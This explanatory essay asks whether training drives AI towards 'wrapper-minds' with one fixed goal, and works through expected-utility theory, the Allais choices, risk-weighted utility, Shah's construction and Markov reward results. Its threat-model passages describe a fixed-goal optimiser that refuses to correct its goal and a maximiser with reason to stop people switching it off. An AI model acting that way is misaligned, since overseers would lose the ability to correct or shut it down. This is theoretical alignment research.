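# Utility functions and wrapper-minds: whether training pushes AI towards one fixed goal

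## What a wrapper-mind is and how the argument for it runs

A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one goal that nothing inside the agent can change. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its situation and uses it to choose actions, such as a person or a chess program. The name comes from *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the second of two posts that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in June 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running discussion of AI risk. He didn't claim the idea was new. He had noticed that people who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's) kept assuming that it would have this structure, and he wanted to know why.

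One argument for expecting wrapper-minds starts from the claim that AI will maximise expected utility, because any other way of choosing leaves it open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, traces this claim to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Getting from there to a wrapper-mind involves three different claims: that a utility function fits the system's behaviour, that the system contains such a function, and that this function is fixed and governs everything else the system does. A system is a wrapper-mind only if the third claim is true of it.

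### Four properties

In his earlier post, *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, nostalgebraist lists the assumptions he kept meeting. They come to four properties:

1. The agent has a single terminal goal, that is, a goal it pursues for its own sake and not as a means to another.
2. The goal never changes. Left to themselves, the agent's internal workings will not modify it.
3. An outermost process, the wrapper, aims at the goal and picks which of the agent's abilities to use at any moment, and how.
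4. Control runs one way only. The wrapper directs the abilities, and nothing that happens among the abilities can reach back and alter the goal.

An agent can keep the same goal without an outermost process that enforces it. Someone may have a single lifelong ambition but put hunger or affection first on most days. An agent might also keep one goal throughout its existence merely because nothing ever disturbed it. One-way control is a stronger condition, which requires that no discovery or argument could disturb the goal.

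He illustrates this with chess. Suppose an AGI has the terminal goal of making paperclips and also plays chess very well. While it plays, it may run an internal routine that optimises for winning. This routine explains the wins, because the goal of making paperclips includes no knowledge of how to play chess. He takes the same view of much broader abilities, such as planning, proving theorems or working out what other people are thinking. Each is a capacity to achieve some subgoal, and each would work just as well for a different terminal goal. So if these abilities explain the AGI's success, it is fair to ask why we should expect a wrapper around them. He points out that humans far outstripped other apes without one. People reason from means to ends in every part of their lives, but their goals change as they go, and they often welcome the change.

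In a footnote to the same post, he says he cares only whether an AGI must have fixed preferences, not whether they must be consistent. Preferences are consistent if they fit together at any one time, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. They are fixed if they stay the same over time. A woman who ranks careers in a coherent order at twenty, and in a different but equally coherent order at forty, has consistent preferences at both ages, but not fixed ones. In the posts he had read on whether AGIs would become consistent, he found that the writers all assumed fixity without saying so.

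### AlphaZero, a wrapper built on purpose

At least one well-known system, AlphaZero, has something close to this structure, and it also shows how training works. AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its two main parts are a neural network and a search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

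A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. AlphaZero's network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a number that forecasts the result of the game. The move probabilities are an example of a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what an agent has observed. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines AlphaZero's policy as a distribution over actions for each state of the board. AlphaZero then searches by simulating continuations from the current position. At every turn, the search favours moves that it has tried little, to which the network gives a high probability, and that have led to good forecasts. AlphaZero then chooses its actual move according to how often the search visited each candidate.

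The network starts with random parameters and learns by playing against itself. The rules of the game supply a score at the end: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Such a score is a reward, a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that preceded it. Silver and colleagues combine it with the search's results in a single measure of error:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

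Here z is the actual result and v is the network's forecast, so the first term grows as the forecast gets worse. The second grows as the network's move probabilities, p, depart from those the search produced, π. The last term penalizes large values of the parameters, θ, with c setting the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the error, moves every parameter slightly in that direction, and repeats. AlphaZero's training ran for 700,000 such steps. No programmer wrote down how to defend a weak pawn. The network acquired whatever skill it has at this because parameters that encoded the skill gave a lower error.

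The search fits nostalgebraist's description fairly well. It sits outside the network and picks the moves, and nothing the network computes can make a lost game count as a win. The fit is imperfect because the search seldom reaches the end of a game, so it relies on the network's forecasts, which training keeps changing even though the scoring rule stays fixed.

In a footnote to his second post, nostalgebraist mentions AlphaZero as a rare exception, a wrapper that people built deliberately. He adds that it plays very well without the wrapper, which he counts as further evidence that wrappers are not inevitable. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, for AlphaZero with and without search, based on a tournament among chess programs. AlphaZero earned 2470 with 400 simulations of search and 1777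 with its policy network alone. Under the usual Elo formula, the weaker version would score about two points in a hundred games against the stronger one. With the policy network alone, the success rate on chess puzzles also fell from 95.6% to 56.1%. A version using only AlphaZero's forecasts of the game's result did better, at 1992, but it has to score the position after each legal move and choose the best, which is itself a small wrapper.

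The remark holds up better for AlphaZero's open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero. Its policy network alone earned a rating of 2292 in the same tournament, level with a searchless network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which played at grandmaster strength against people online. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, likewise describe recent Leela networks as grandmaster-level without search. They also examine a position in which White can give checkmate at once. The network assigns the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a different move 35.8%, although a search one move deep would have found the mate.

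So most of the skill can be in the network, as nostalgebraist supposed, although the wrapper adds a good deal. But the example is weaker evidence about whether a wrapper is inevitable than he suggests, because AlphaZero's network learned its moves by imitating the search. We can't tell from how well the network plays without the wrapper how good it would have become if it had been trained without one.

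### Why the structure would be dangerous

The second post is, by nostalgebraist's own account, "more poetic than argumentative", but it contains two arguments. One is that a powerful optimiser with nothing to moderate it will push the world towards whatever scores highest on its exact goal, and extreme states that look excellent by one standard tend to look terrible by nearly any other. In his view, it would not be enough for the optimiser to share most of a person's preferences, because it would sacrifice everything the shared preferences left out.

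His other argument is that a wrapper-mind would not correct its goal. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty, each interest growing out of the last as the person understands more. A wrapper-mind's understanding may grow in the same way, but its goal stays in the terms in which it was first set. Even if it came to see that the goal rests on a childish confusion, it would keep pursuing it. An AGI without the wrapper might be morally uncertain, as people are, and open to persuasion. He does not think that would make it safe. He expects humans to lose their place as the dominant species either way, but thinks losing it to an AGI without the wrapper would be a much lesser disaster.

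Commenters under the post challenged both points. Donald Hobson replied that if you care about three things and a powerful agent cares about two of them, the result may still be pretty good. He also observed that a goal open to change need not be open to reasons. For example, a paperclip maximiser might switch to staples on seeing a walrus in a hat. This second reply seems right, and if so, lacking a wrapper does not by itself make an agent easier to live with. Another commenter, Darcey, asked about an agent with a fixed instruction to maximise paperclips that must learn from people what a paperclip is, and so changes its behaviour as their usage changes. By the four properties it is still a wrapper-mind, since it cannot revise the instruction to follow people's usage, but from outside its goal would appear to change.

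### The argument in four steps

Darcey's case depends on distinguishing what a system does from the mechanism that does it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this distinction with a bottle cap. A designer searched among possible shapes for one that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, which its behaviour alone does not establish. Describing behaviour alone requires a weaker notion. An agent is representable as a utility maximiser if it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whatever goes on inside.

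Vladimir Nesov put the case for expecting wrapper-minds in a single sentence of a comment under nostalgebraist's second post: consistent decision-making seems to imply them, and optimisation pressure drives systems towards them. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An agent that chooses consistently is representable as a utility maximiser.
2. An agent that chooses inconsistently loses something it wants.
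3. Training removes behaviour that loses.
4. Therefore a strongly trained system ends up governed by one fixed ordering of outcomes.

Step 1 rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved from a short list of axioms about preference. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that the theorem assumes the agent has a preference ordering over outcomes. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent without one. The opposite worry is that if any behaviour fits some utility function, being representable as a utility maximiser does little to set an agent apart.

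The usual illustration of step 2 is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each exchange it likes. After three exchanges it holds what it started with and is three cents poorer. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* generalises from such cases, holding that violations of the rules of probability and decision theory correspond to destructive or dominated behaviour. (A course of action is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.) The step could fail if an agent can break the rules and still avoid every such loss, and Bales, in Harris's summary, denies that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility. What counts as a loss also depends on what the agent really prefers. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* stresses that an agent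 is not consistent just because an observer can interpret its actions as consistent.

*Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) supports step 3. It gives two independent reasons to think that any AI powerful enough to matter to humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure: the practicable ways of making such a system involve that pressure, and the system would be expected to apply it to itself. A system that runs on a known algorithm and does not improve itself may be an exception. According to Arbital, the pressure should eliminate violations so easy to compute that humans could predict them, but others that nobody can foresee may remain.

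Even strong pressure can remove an inconsistency only if it acts on that inconsistency. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* lists conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to bother, be moved by that prospect towards consistency, and be able to alter its own preferences. Similar conditions might apply to an outside party with power over the agent, such as a training process. Steps 2 and 3 may involve different losses. The circle of trades is a loss by the agent's own preferences, whereas gradient descent responds only to error as the training measures it, so it puts no pressure on an inconsistency that never raises that error.

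The conclusion, step 4, goes beyond the premises in two ways. First, it infers a mechanism from behaviour. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* distinguishes agents that merely maximise some expected utility from agents with an explicitly represented utility function, and suggests that goal-driven behaviour would come mostly from the latter. Second, it infers a fixed goal from consistent decisions, a step nostalgebraist had questioned. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout under the second post, asked Nesov why consistent decisions should imply wrapper-minds at all, and whether the supposed pressure came from gradient descent or from the networks optimising themselves. Nesov answered that he had been citing the standard reasons and did not necessarily accept their relevance. He expected that human-like AGIs would lack the wrapper-mind structure but would eventually do well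 to build something that had it. Several replies to the first post make the related argument that an agent with shifting goals would have its own reasons to make them stable.

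## What the expected-utility theorem proves and what it leaves open

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which they published in the 1940s, consistency has an exact meaning: the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms.

The agent's preferences range over lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each of a set of possible outcomes, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery that gives it a probability of 1. For lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If Y ≽ X as well, the agent is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y. If not, it strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives X with probability p and Y otherwise.

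### The four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the axioms in roughly this form, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

1. Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries, though it may rank them equally.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then there is a probability p, from 0 to 1, such that Y ~ pX + (1 − p)Z. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
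4. Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

Independence is plausible because a lottery gives only one of its prizes. At a meal, the wine may affect which main course you want, since you will have both. But if a coin toss gives you water on tails and your choice of tea or coffee on heads, you won't have the water with either drink, so it is hard to see why the water should affect which one you choose.

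Continuity can look false when one outcome is terrible. Many people would say that they wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a very small risk of death. Completeness is more contentious, because an agent may have no settled view on how two very different options compare.

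The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes of X and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The "only if" means that if an agent violates any of the axioms, no choice of numbers will represent its preferences in this way.

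### Building a utility function by hand

Suppose a woman prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. We can give the concert a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0, then find the film's utility by offering her a choice between the film for certain and a gamble that gives the concert with probability p and the evening at home otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is 0.95 and the film when p is 0.2. Continuity implies that she is indifferent at some probability in between, say 0.7. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the film must have a utility of 0.7 too.

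Now take two lotteries that she has never considered:

- L gives a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of the evening at home. Its expected utility is 0.6.
- M gives a 90% chance of the film and a 10% chance of the evening at home. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

The axioms imply that she prefers M, which has the higher expected utility. She is indifferent between the film and the 70% gamble, so by independence she is also indifferent between M and a version of M that replaces the film with this gamble. If she treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final chances, the new version gives the concert with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the evening at home with probability 0.37. L offers the same two outcomes but only a 60% chance of the concert. Independence also implies that she prefers the larger chance of the better outcome, so she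 prefers the new version to L. By transitivity, she also prefers M to L.

The same method works for any finite number of outcomes. Each lottery is equivalent to some gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. The figure of 0.7 represents the woman's preference between a film and a gamble, not how much she enjoys films, and she may never have had that number in mind.

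The choice of 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, the evening at home gets 20, the film 27 and the concert 30. L now has an expected utility of 26 and M has 26.3, so M still ranks higher. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero and their unit.

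On both scales, the gap between the evening at home and the film is 7/3 times the gap between the film and the concert, so that ratio reflects her preferences. But we can't say that the film is 70% as good as the concert, because on the second scale the figure would be 90%. We also can't compare her utilities with another person's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people may rank every lottery alike even though one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad.

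But the numbers must do more than put the three outcomes in the right order. If we square the original utilities, the film gets 0.49, which is still between 0 and 1. But M's expected utility falls to 0.441, below L's, so the numbers no longer fit her preferences.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives them from preferences. Savage's agent ranks acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, we can infer that she thinks rain more likely. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy six axioms, she ranks acts by expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and with utilities that are unique except for their zero and unit. The theorem requires her to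 have preferences over a huge range of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in the early 1950s in which many people violate independence. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D:

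| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose C over D because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

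No utility function fits both choices. We are free to set u($0) = 0. If the agent prefers A to B, then

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m), and so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

If it prefers C to D, then

0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m).

These contradict each other. The table shows that the choices violate independence. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence they should make no difference to either choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to D and B to C.

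*Replies to Commentators* (2017), by the philosopher Lara Buchak, describes experiments in which fewer than half of subjects chose this way, though accounts of the paradox often claim that most people do. In two studies that MacCrimmon published in 1968, about 40% of subjects made Allais's choices. He also showed them a prepared argument for those choices and another for the choices that fit expected utility, and asked which was more logical. In one study 80% picked the argument for Allais's choices, and in the other 50% did. When Oliver (2003) replaced the money with health outcomes, 14 of 38 subjects chose in the same pattern.

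A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews distinguishes three responses to choices that seem to violate expected utility theory: reject the theory, call the choices irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the choices fit the theory. Buchak rejects the theory.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory already allows for some caution. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, an agent will turn down some gambles that would make it richer on average. But this can't explain all caution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that the explanation has absurd consequences. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a fifty-fifty gamble between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich it was. It must then also refuse a fifty-fifty gamble between losing $1,000 and winning any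 sum at all.

Buchak adds the agent's attitude to risk as a third component alongside utilities and probabilities. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) gives the example of a man choosing between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose it.

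We can reach the same figure by adding up improvements. He is sure of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a further 1. So the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. Buchak passes each of these probabilities through a risk function, r, before multiplying. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, ordered from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is

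REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability. The start-up's value drops to 3.10 and the man takes the stable job.

The same risk function permits the Allais choices. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, work through Buchak's illustration, in which $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

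- A is worth 1.
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901.
- C is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.
- D is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.

So A beats B and C beats D. In both choices, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning at least a million by one percentage point. This reduces the weight on that chance by 0.0199 when it falls from 1 to 0.99, but by only 0.0021 when it falls from 0.11 to 0.10. With this risk function, the same preferences follow from any utilities that make going from nothing to $5 million worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as going from nothing to $1 million.

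To allow this, Buchak replaces Savage's version of the independence axiom with weaker conditions. Her representation theorem yields probabilities, a risk function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. An agent can therefore have a well-defined utility function without maximising expected utility.

Unlike expected utility, Buchak's theory can give different answers depending on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. With the risk function r(p) = p², it is worth 5/9. But if we first combine the two worse outcomes and give them the risk-weighted value of a fifty-fifty gamble between them (1/4), the whole gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak accepts that her formula applies only to outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about.

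A sum of money isn't an outcome of that kind, since a millionaire's life may still go well or badly. When Thoma and Weisberg treated each prize as a bell-shaped spread of possible lives, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on Buchak's utility scale, the value of A fell to about 0.887 and that of B to about 0.900, so the theory recommended B, the opposite of the choice it was meant to permit. Buchak replies that different assumptions about the spread, with a long tail of bad lives for millionaires and of good lives for everyone else, can restore the pattern. She also replies that people take the choices at face value, as if the million really were a certain good. Her second reply seems more convincing, as she concedes that the assumptions about the spread are speculative. But it means that the Allais choices show how people reason about an idealised problem, and a risk-weighted agent might choose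 differently with real money.

Critics also object that agents who violate independence sometimes have a reason to refuse free information before they decide, which an expected-utility maximiser never has. These agents may also make plans they later have reason to abandon. Buchak argues that none of these objections shows such agents to be irrational.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem places no restriction on what counts as an outcome, which is why redescribing the Allais choices can work. Suppose winning nothing under B means winning nothing and regretting the guaranteed million you turned down. That outcome differs from winning nothing under C, so it can have a different utility, which removes the contradiction. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson tries to prevent convenient redescriptions with a rule that treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality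 requires indifference between them. But applying the rule requires a prior view of what rationality requires, which the four axioms don't supply. Outcomes may also include facts about the agent's own conduct, such as whether it told a lie, so an agent that cares about honesty can satisfy the axioms just as well as one that cares only about the number of paperclips.

The axioms also concern preferences at a single time. Before he sails, Ulysses prefers reaching home to staying with the Sirens, but he expects to prefer staying once he hears them sing. Each ranking could satisfy all four axioms, and each would then have its own utility function. The theorem doesn't link the two functions, so it doesn't support the assumption nostalgebraist questioned, that an agent with consistent preferences will also have fixed ones.

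The theorem supports the claim that a utility function fits an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent contains one or how the agent makes its choices. The woman choosing between concerts and films might calculate expected utilities, follow habits, or look up the answer in a long list someone else compiled. If her preferences over lotteries are the same in each case, so is her utility function. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a function corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, or only summarises preferences. For Savage's version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that the probabilities and utilities we derive need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula may fit its psychology better.

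Whether any real agent satisfies the axioms is an empirical question. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, distinguishes axioms as descriptions of how people choose from axioms as recommendations, and thinks transitivity is plausibly false as a description. It would be hard to confirm that an agent satisfies all the axioms, because even three outcomes can form infinitely many lotteries and we only see a finite number of choices. To argue that a capable agent must satisfy the axioms, we need a reason from outside the theorem. The usual one is the threat of a money pump, a losing series of trades like the circle from A to B to C.

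## Why a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

A money pump works only if an agent's last trade brings it back to where it began. The agent that pays to trade in a circle among A, B and C has lost three cents for nothing if it cares only about what it holds and how much money it has. If it also cares about having made the trades, it may have got something it wanted for its money. Once outcomes can include everything that happens, including the agent's own actions, any behaviour fits some utility function.

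### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed this in 2018 in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, using a construction that he noted others had given before him. Take any policy, and let a history be the whole sequence of the agent's observations and actions up to some moment. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

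For any policy, we can define a utility function U that gives an agent 1 at each step where it acts as the policy would and 0 at each step where it doesn't. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, so it maximises the sum of U. This argument assumes nothing about the policy.

A robot controlled by a random number generator can count as a perfect maximiser of U. Each second the generator produces a 0 or a 1, and the robot twitches left on a 0 and right on a 1. If we count the generator's output as an observation, U gives 1 for a left twitch after a 0 and for a right twitch after a 1. Over ten seconds the robot earns 10, the maximum, while a robot that twitched the wrong way once would earn 9.

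David Krueger, a co-author of an earlier paper containing the construction, pointed out that it can fail when the process can end early. Suppose the robot's third twitch sends it off the edge of a table and breaks it, so that it earns only 3. A robot that twitched the wrong way at the third second, stayed on the table and then obeyed the generator again would earn 2 + 0 + 7 = 9, so the robot that fell is no longer the maximiser. Krueger proposed giving 0 at every step after the first deviation, so that the second robot earns only 2. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been assuming a process that never ends, where either version works. In its simplest form, the repaired function gives 1 to every complete history in which the agent always follows its policy, and 0 to every other history.

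We can't use this function to predict the robot's next twitch, because we need to know the robot's policy to write the function down. A robot with the opposite wiring also maximises a function of this kind, and so does a stone. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez compares explaining behaviour this way to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

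The function also gives us no reason to expect the behaviour that makes people worry about utility maximisers. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to collect spare parts and to stop anyone from switching it off. The random twitcher has no such reason, and it does nothing to repair itself if it breaks. A small mistake in a function like this also need not be disastrous, whereas it would be with the extreme optimiser that nostalgebraist fears. Shah imagines a function that wrongly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. Maximising it might lead to a stubbed toe, but not to a catastrophe.

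The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rule out some ways of ranking lotteries. But in a world without chance, as Shah observes, they only require a transitive ordering of outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories, we can always construct such an ordering by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it passed up.

### Places and journeys

The result therefore depends on what we count as an outcome. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the example of an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose that it cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has, and that it could have stayed put each time. Write u(F), u(J) and u(B) for the utilities of being in the three cities, and c for the utility it loses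 by paying $50. Its choices imply

u(J) − c > u(F), u(B) − c > u(J) and u(F) − c > u(B).

Adding these together gives −3c > 0, which is impossible if the agent values money, so no utility function over cities and money fits the journey. The contradiction disappears if outcomes are trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions, because the agent may value the round trip at more than $150. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires us to define utility over states rather than trajectories.

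We could define utility only over states of the world, but that would exclude some sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world could show whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier years might be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who would not be satisfied to play the final note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who think of morality in terms of duty or character care about what they do along the way as well as how things turn out. Limits on an AI service's running time and resources are another example.

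Even a utility function over states will fit the circular journey if we describe the states finely enough. A traveller who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older and remembers the trip, so the journey ends in a different state from the one it started in. We normally ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though accepting leads to a new state in which you have an ice cream and remember refusing one. But we can't always ignore memories, because an agent may have good reason to leave a pleasant place, inspect an unpleasant one and come back if it learns something on the way.

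Before we can call an agent inconsistent, we have to decide which differences between outcomes matter, and the axioms don't specify this. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and speak instead of goal-directedness, an openly subjective notion. (He later lost confidence in the definitions he had used for coherence over time, though he stood by the broad thrust of the post.) His conclusion seems too pessimistic where we know how an agent was produced. If a training process scores a delivery robot only on parcels delivered and fuel saved, we have a reason to classify outcomes in those terms and to expect that the robot will seldom drive in pointless circles. But this reason comes from facts about the training rather than from the axioms. Katja Grace's reply to Shah for AI Impacts also starts from an agent that already cares about something.

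### Rewards on states and actions

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system using rewards, the usual choice of domain is narrower. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

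In one of their examples, a machine has two states, being in the left room or the right room, and two actions, pressing a red button or a blue one. Pressing either button sends it to the other room. The task is to press a different colour in each room. If we write the colour for the left room first, the acceptable policies are RB and BR, and the unacceptable ones are RR and BB. For a reward function to express the task, RB and BR must earn the same total and the other two must earn less.

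The buttons make no difference to where the machine goes, so each policy's total is the sum of what it earns in the left room and what it earns in the right. Therefore

V(RB) + V(BR) = V(RR) + V(BB),

because both sides contain the earnings from red and from blue in each room exactly once. If RB and BR both earn the highest possible total, RR and BB must earn it too. Nor can we get by with a looser standard on which the acceptable policies may differ in value so long as each beats every unacceptable one. That would make the left side larger than the right.

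The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid can't be expressed by a Markov reward, for a related reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition for a set of policies to be the optimal ones under some Markov reward. The set must consist of every policy that chooses only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is going north from one square and east from the next, which the task forbids. The condition also means that no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

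These failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a richer description of the state can remove the obstacle. If the machine's state includes the last button it pressed, we can reward it for pressing the other colour.

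The result doesn't refute Shah, even in this narrower domain. To rationalise the single policy RB, we can give a reward of 1 for red in the left room, 1 for blue in the right room and 0 for anything else. The same method works for any policy that assigns one action to each state, setting aside differences in states that the agent never reaches, because the function can reward the actions themselves. Markov rewards can't express tasks that allow several policies but forbid mixtures of them, tasks that depend on history that the state doesn't record, or tasks that require randomness.

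### Values on the final state only

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024) removes that freedom. In its setting, nothing is random, the process stops at a fixed time, and only the final state has value.

Suppose an agent can move between any two of three rooms at each step, and its policy is to always stay where it is. If it starts in room 1, it ends there, although it could have ended in room 2, so the policy is optimal only if room 1 is worth at least as much as room 2. But an agent that starts in room 2 also stays, so room 2 must be worth at least as much as room 1. The same goes for room 3. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally valuable, and in that case every policy is optimal.

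The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(S, t) be the best final value the agent can still reach from state S at time t. An optimal policy always moves to an available state with the highest V. If it chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time, then V(A, t) = V(B, t), so the final states it reaches from A and from B must have equal value. If chains of such equalities link all the final states, only uniform values fit the policy. If they don't, Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct values that differ and still make the policy optimal.

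The theorem thus identifies policies that no non-trivial utility function over final states can fit, without using traders or money pumps. Wentworth and Lorell think the common complaint that any system fits some utility function usually comes from not understanding what coherence is about, though they exempt Shah, who made the point for a different purpose. They think the interesting question is whether a system fits a utility function over particular things, especially things far in the future. They stress that the result requires rewards to be zero before the end. If we can choose rewards for earlier steps, we can again fit any policy by rewarding whatever it does enough to outweigh everything later.

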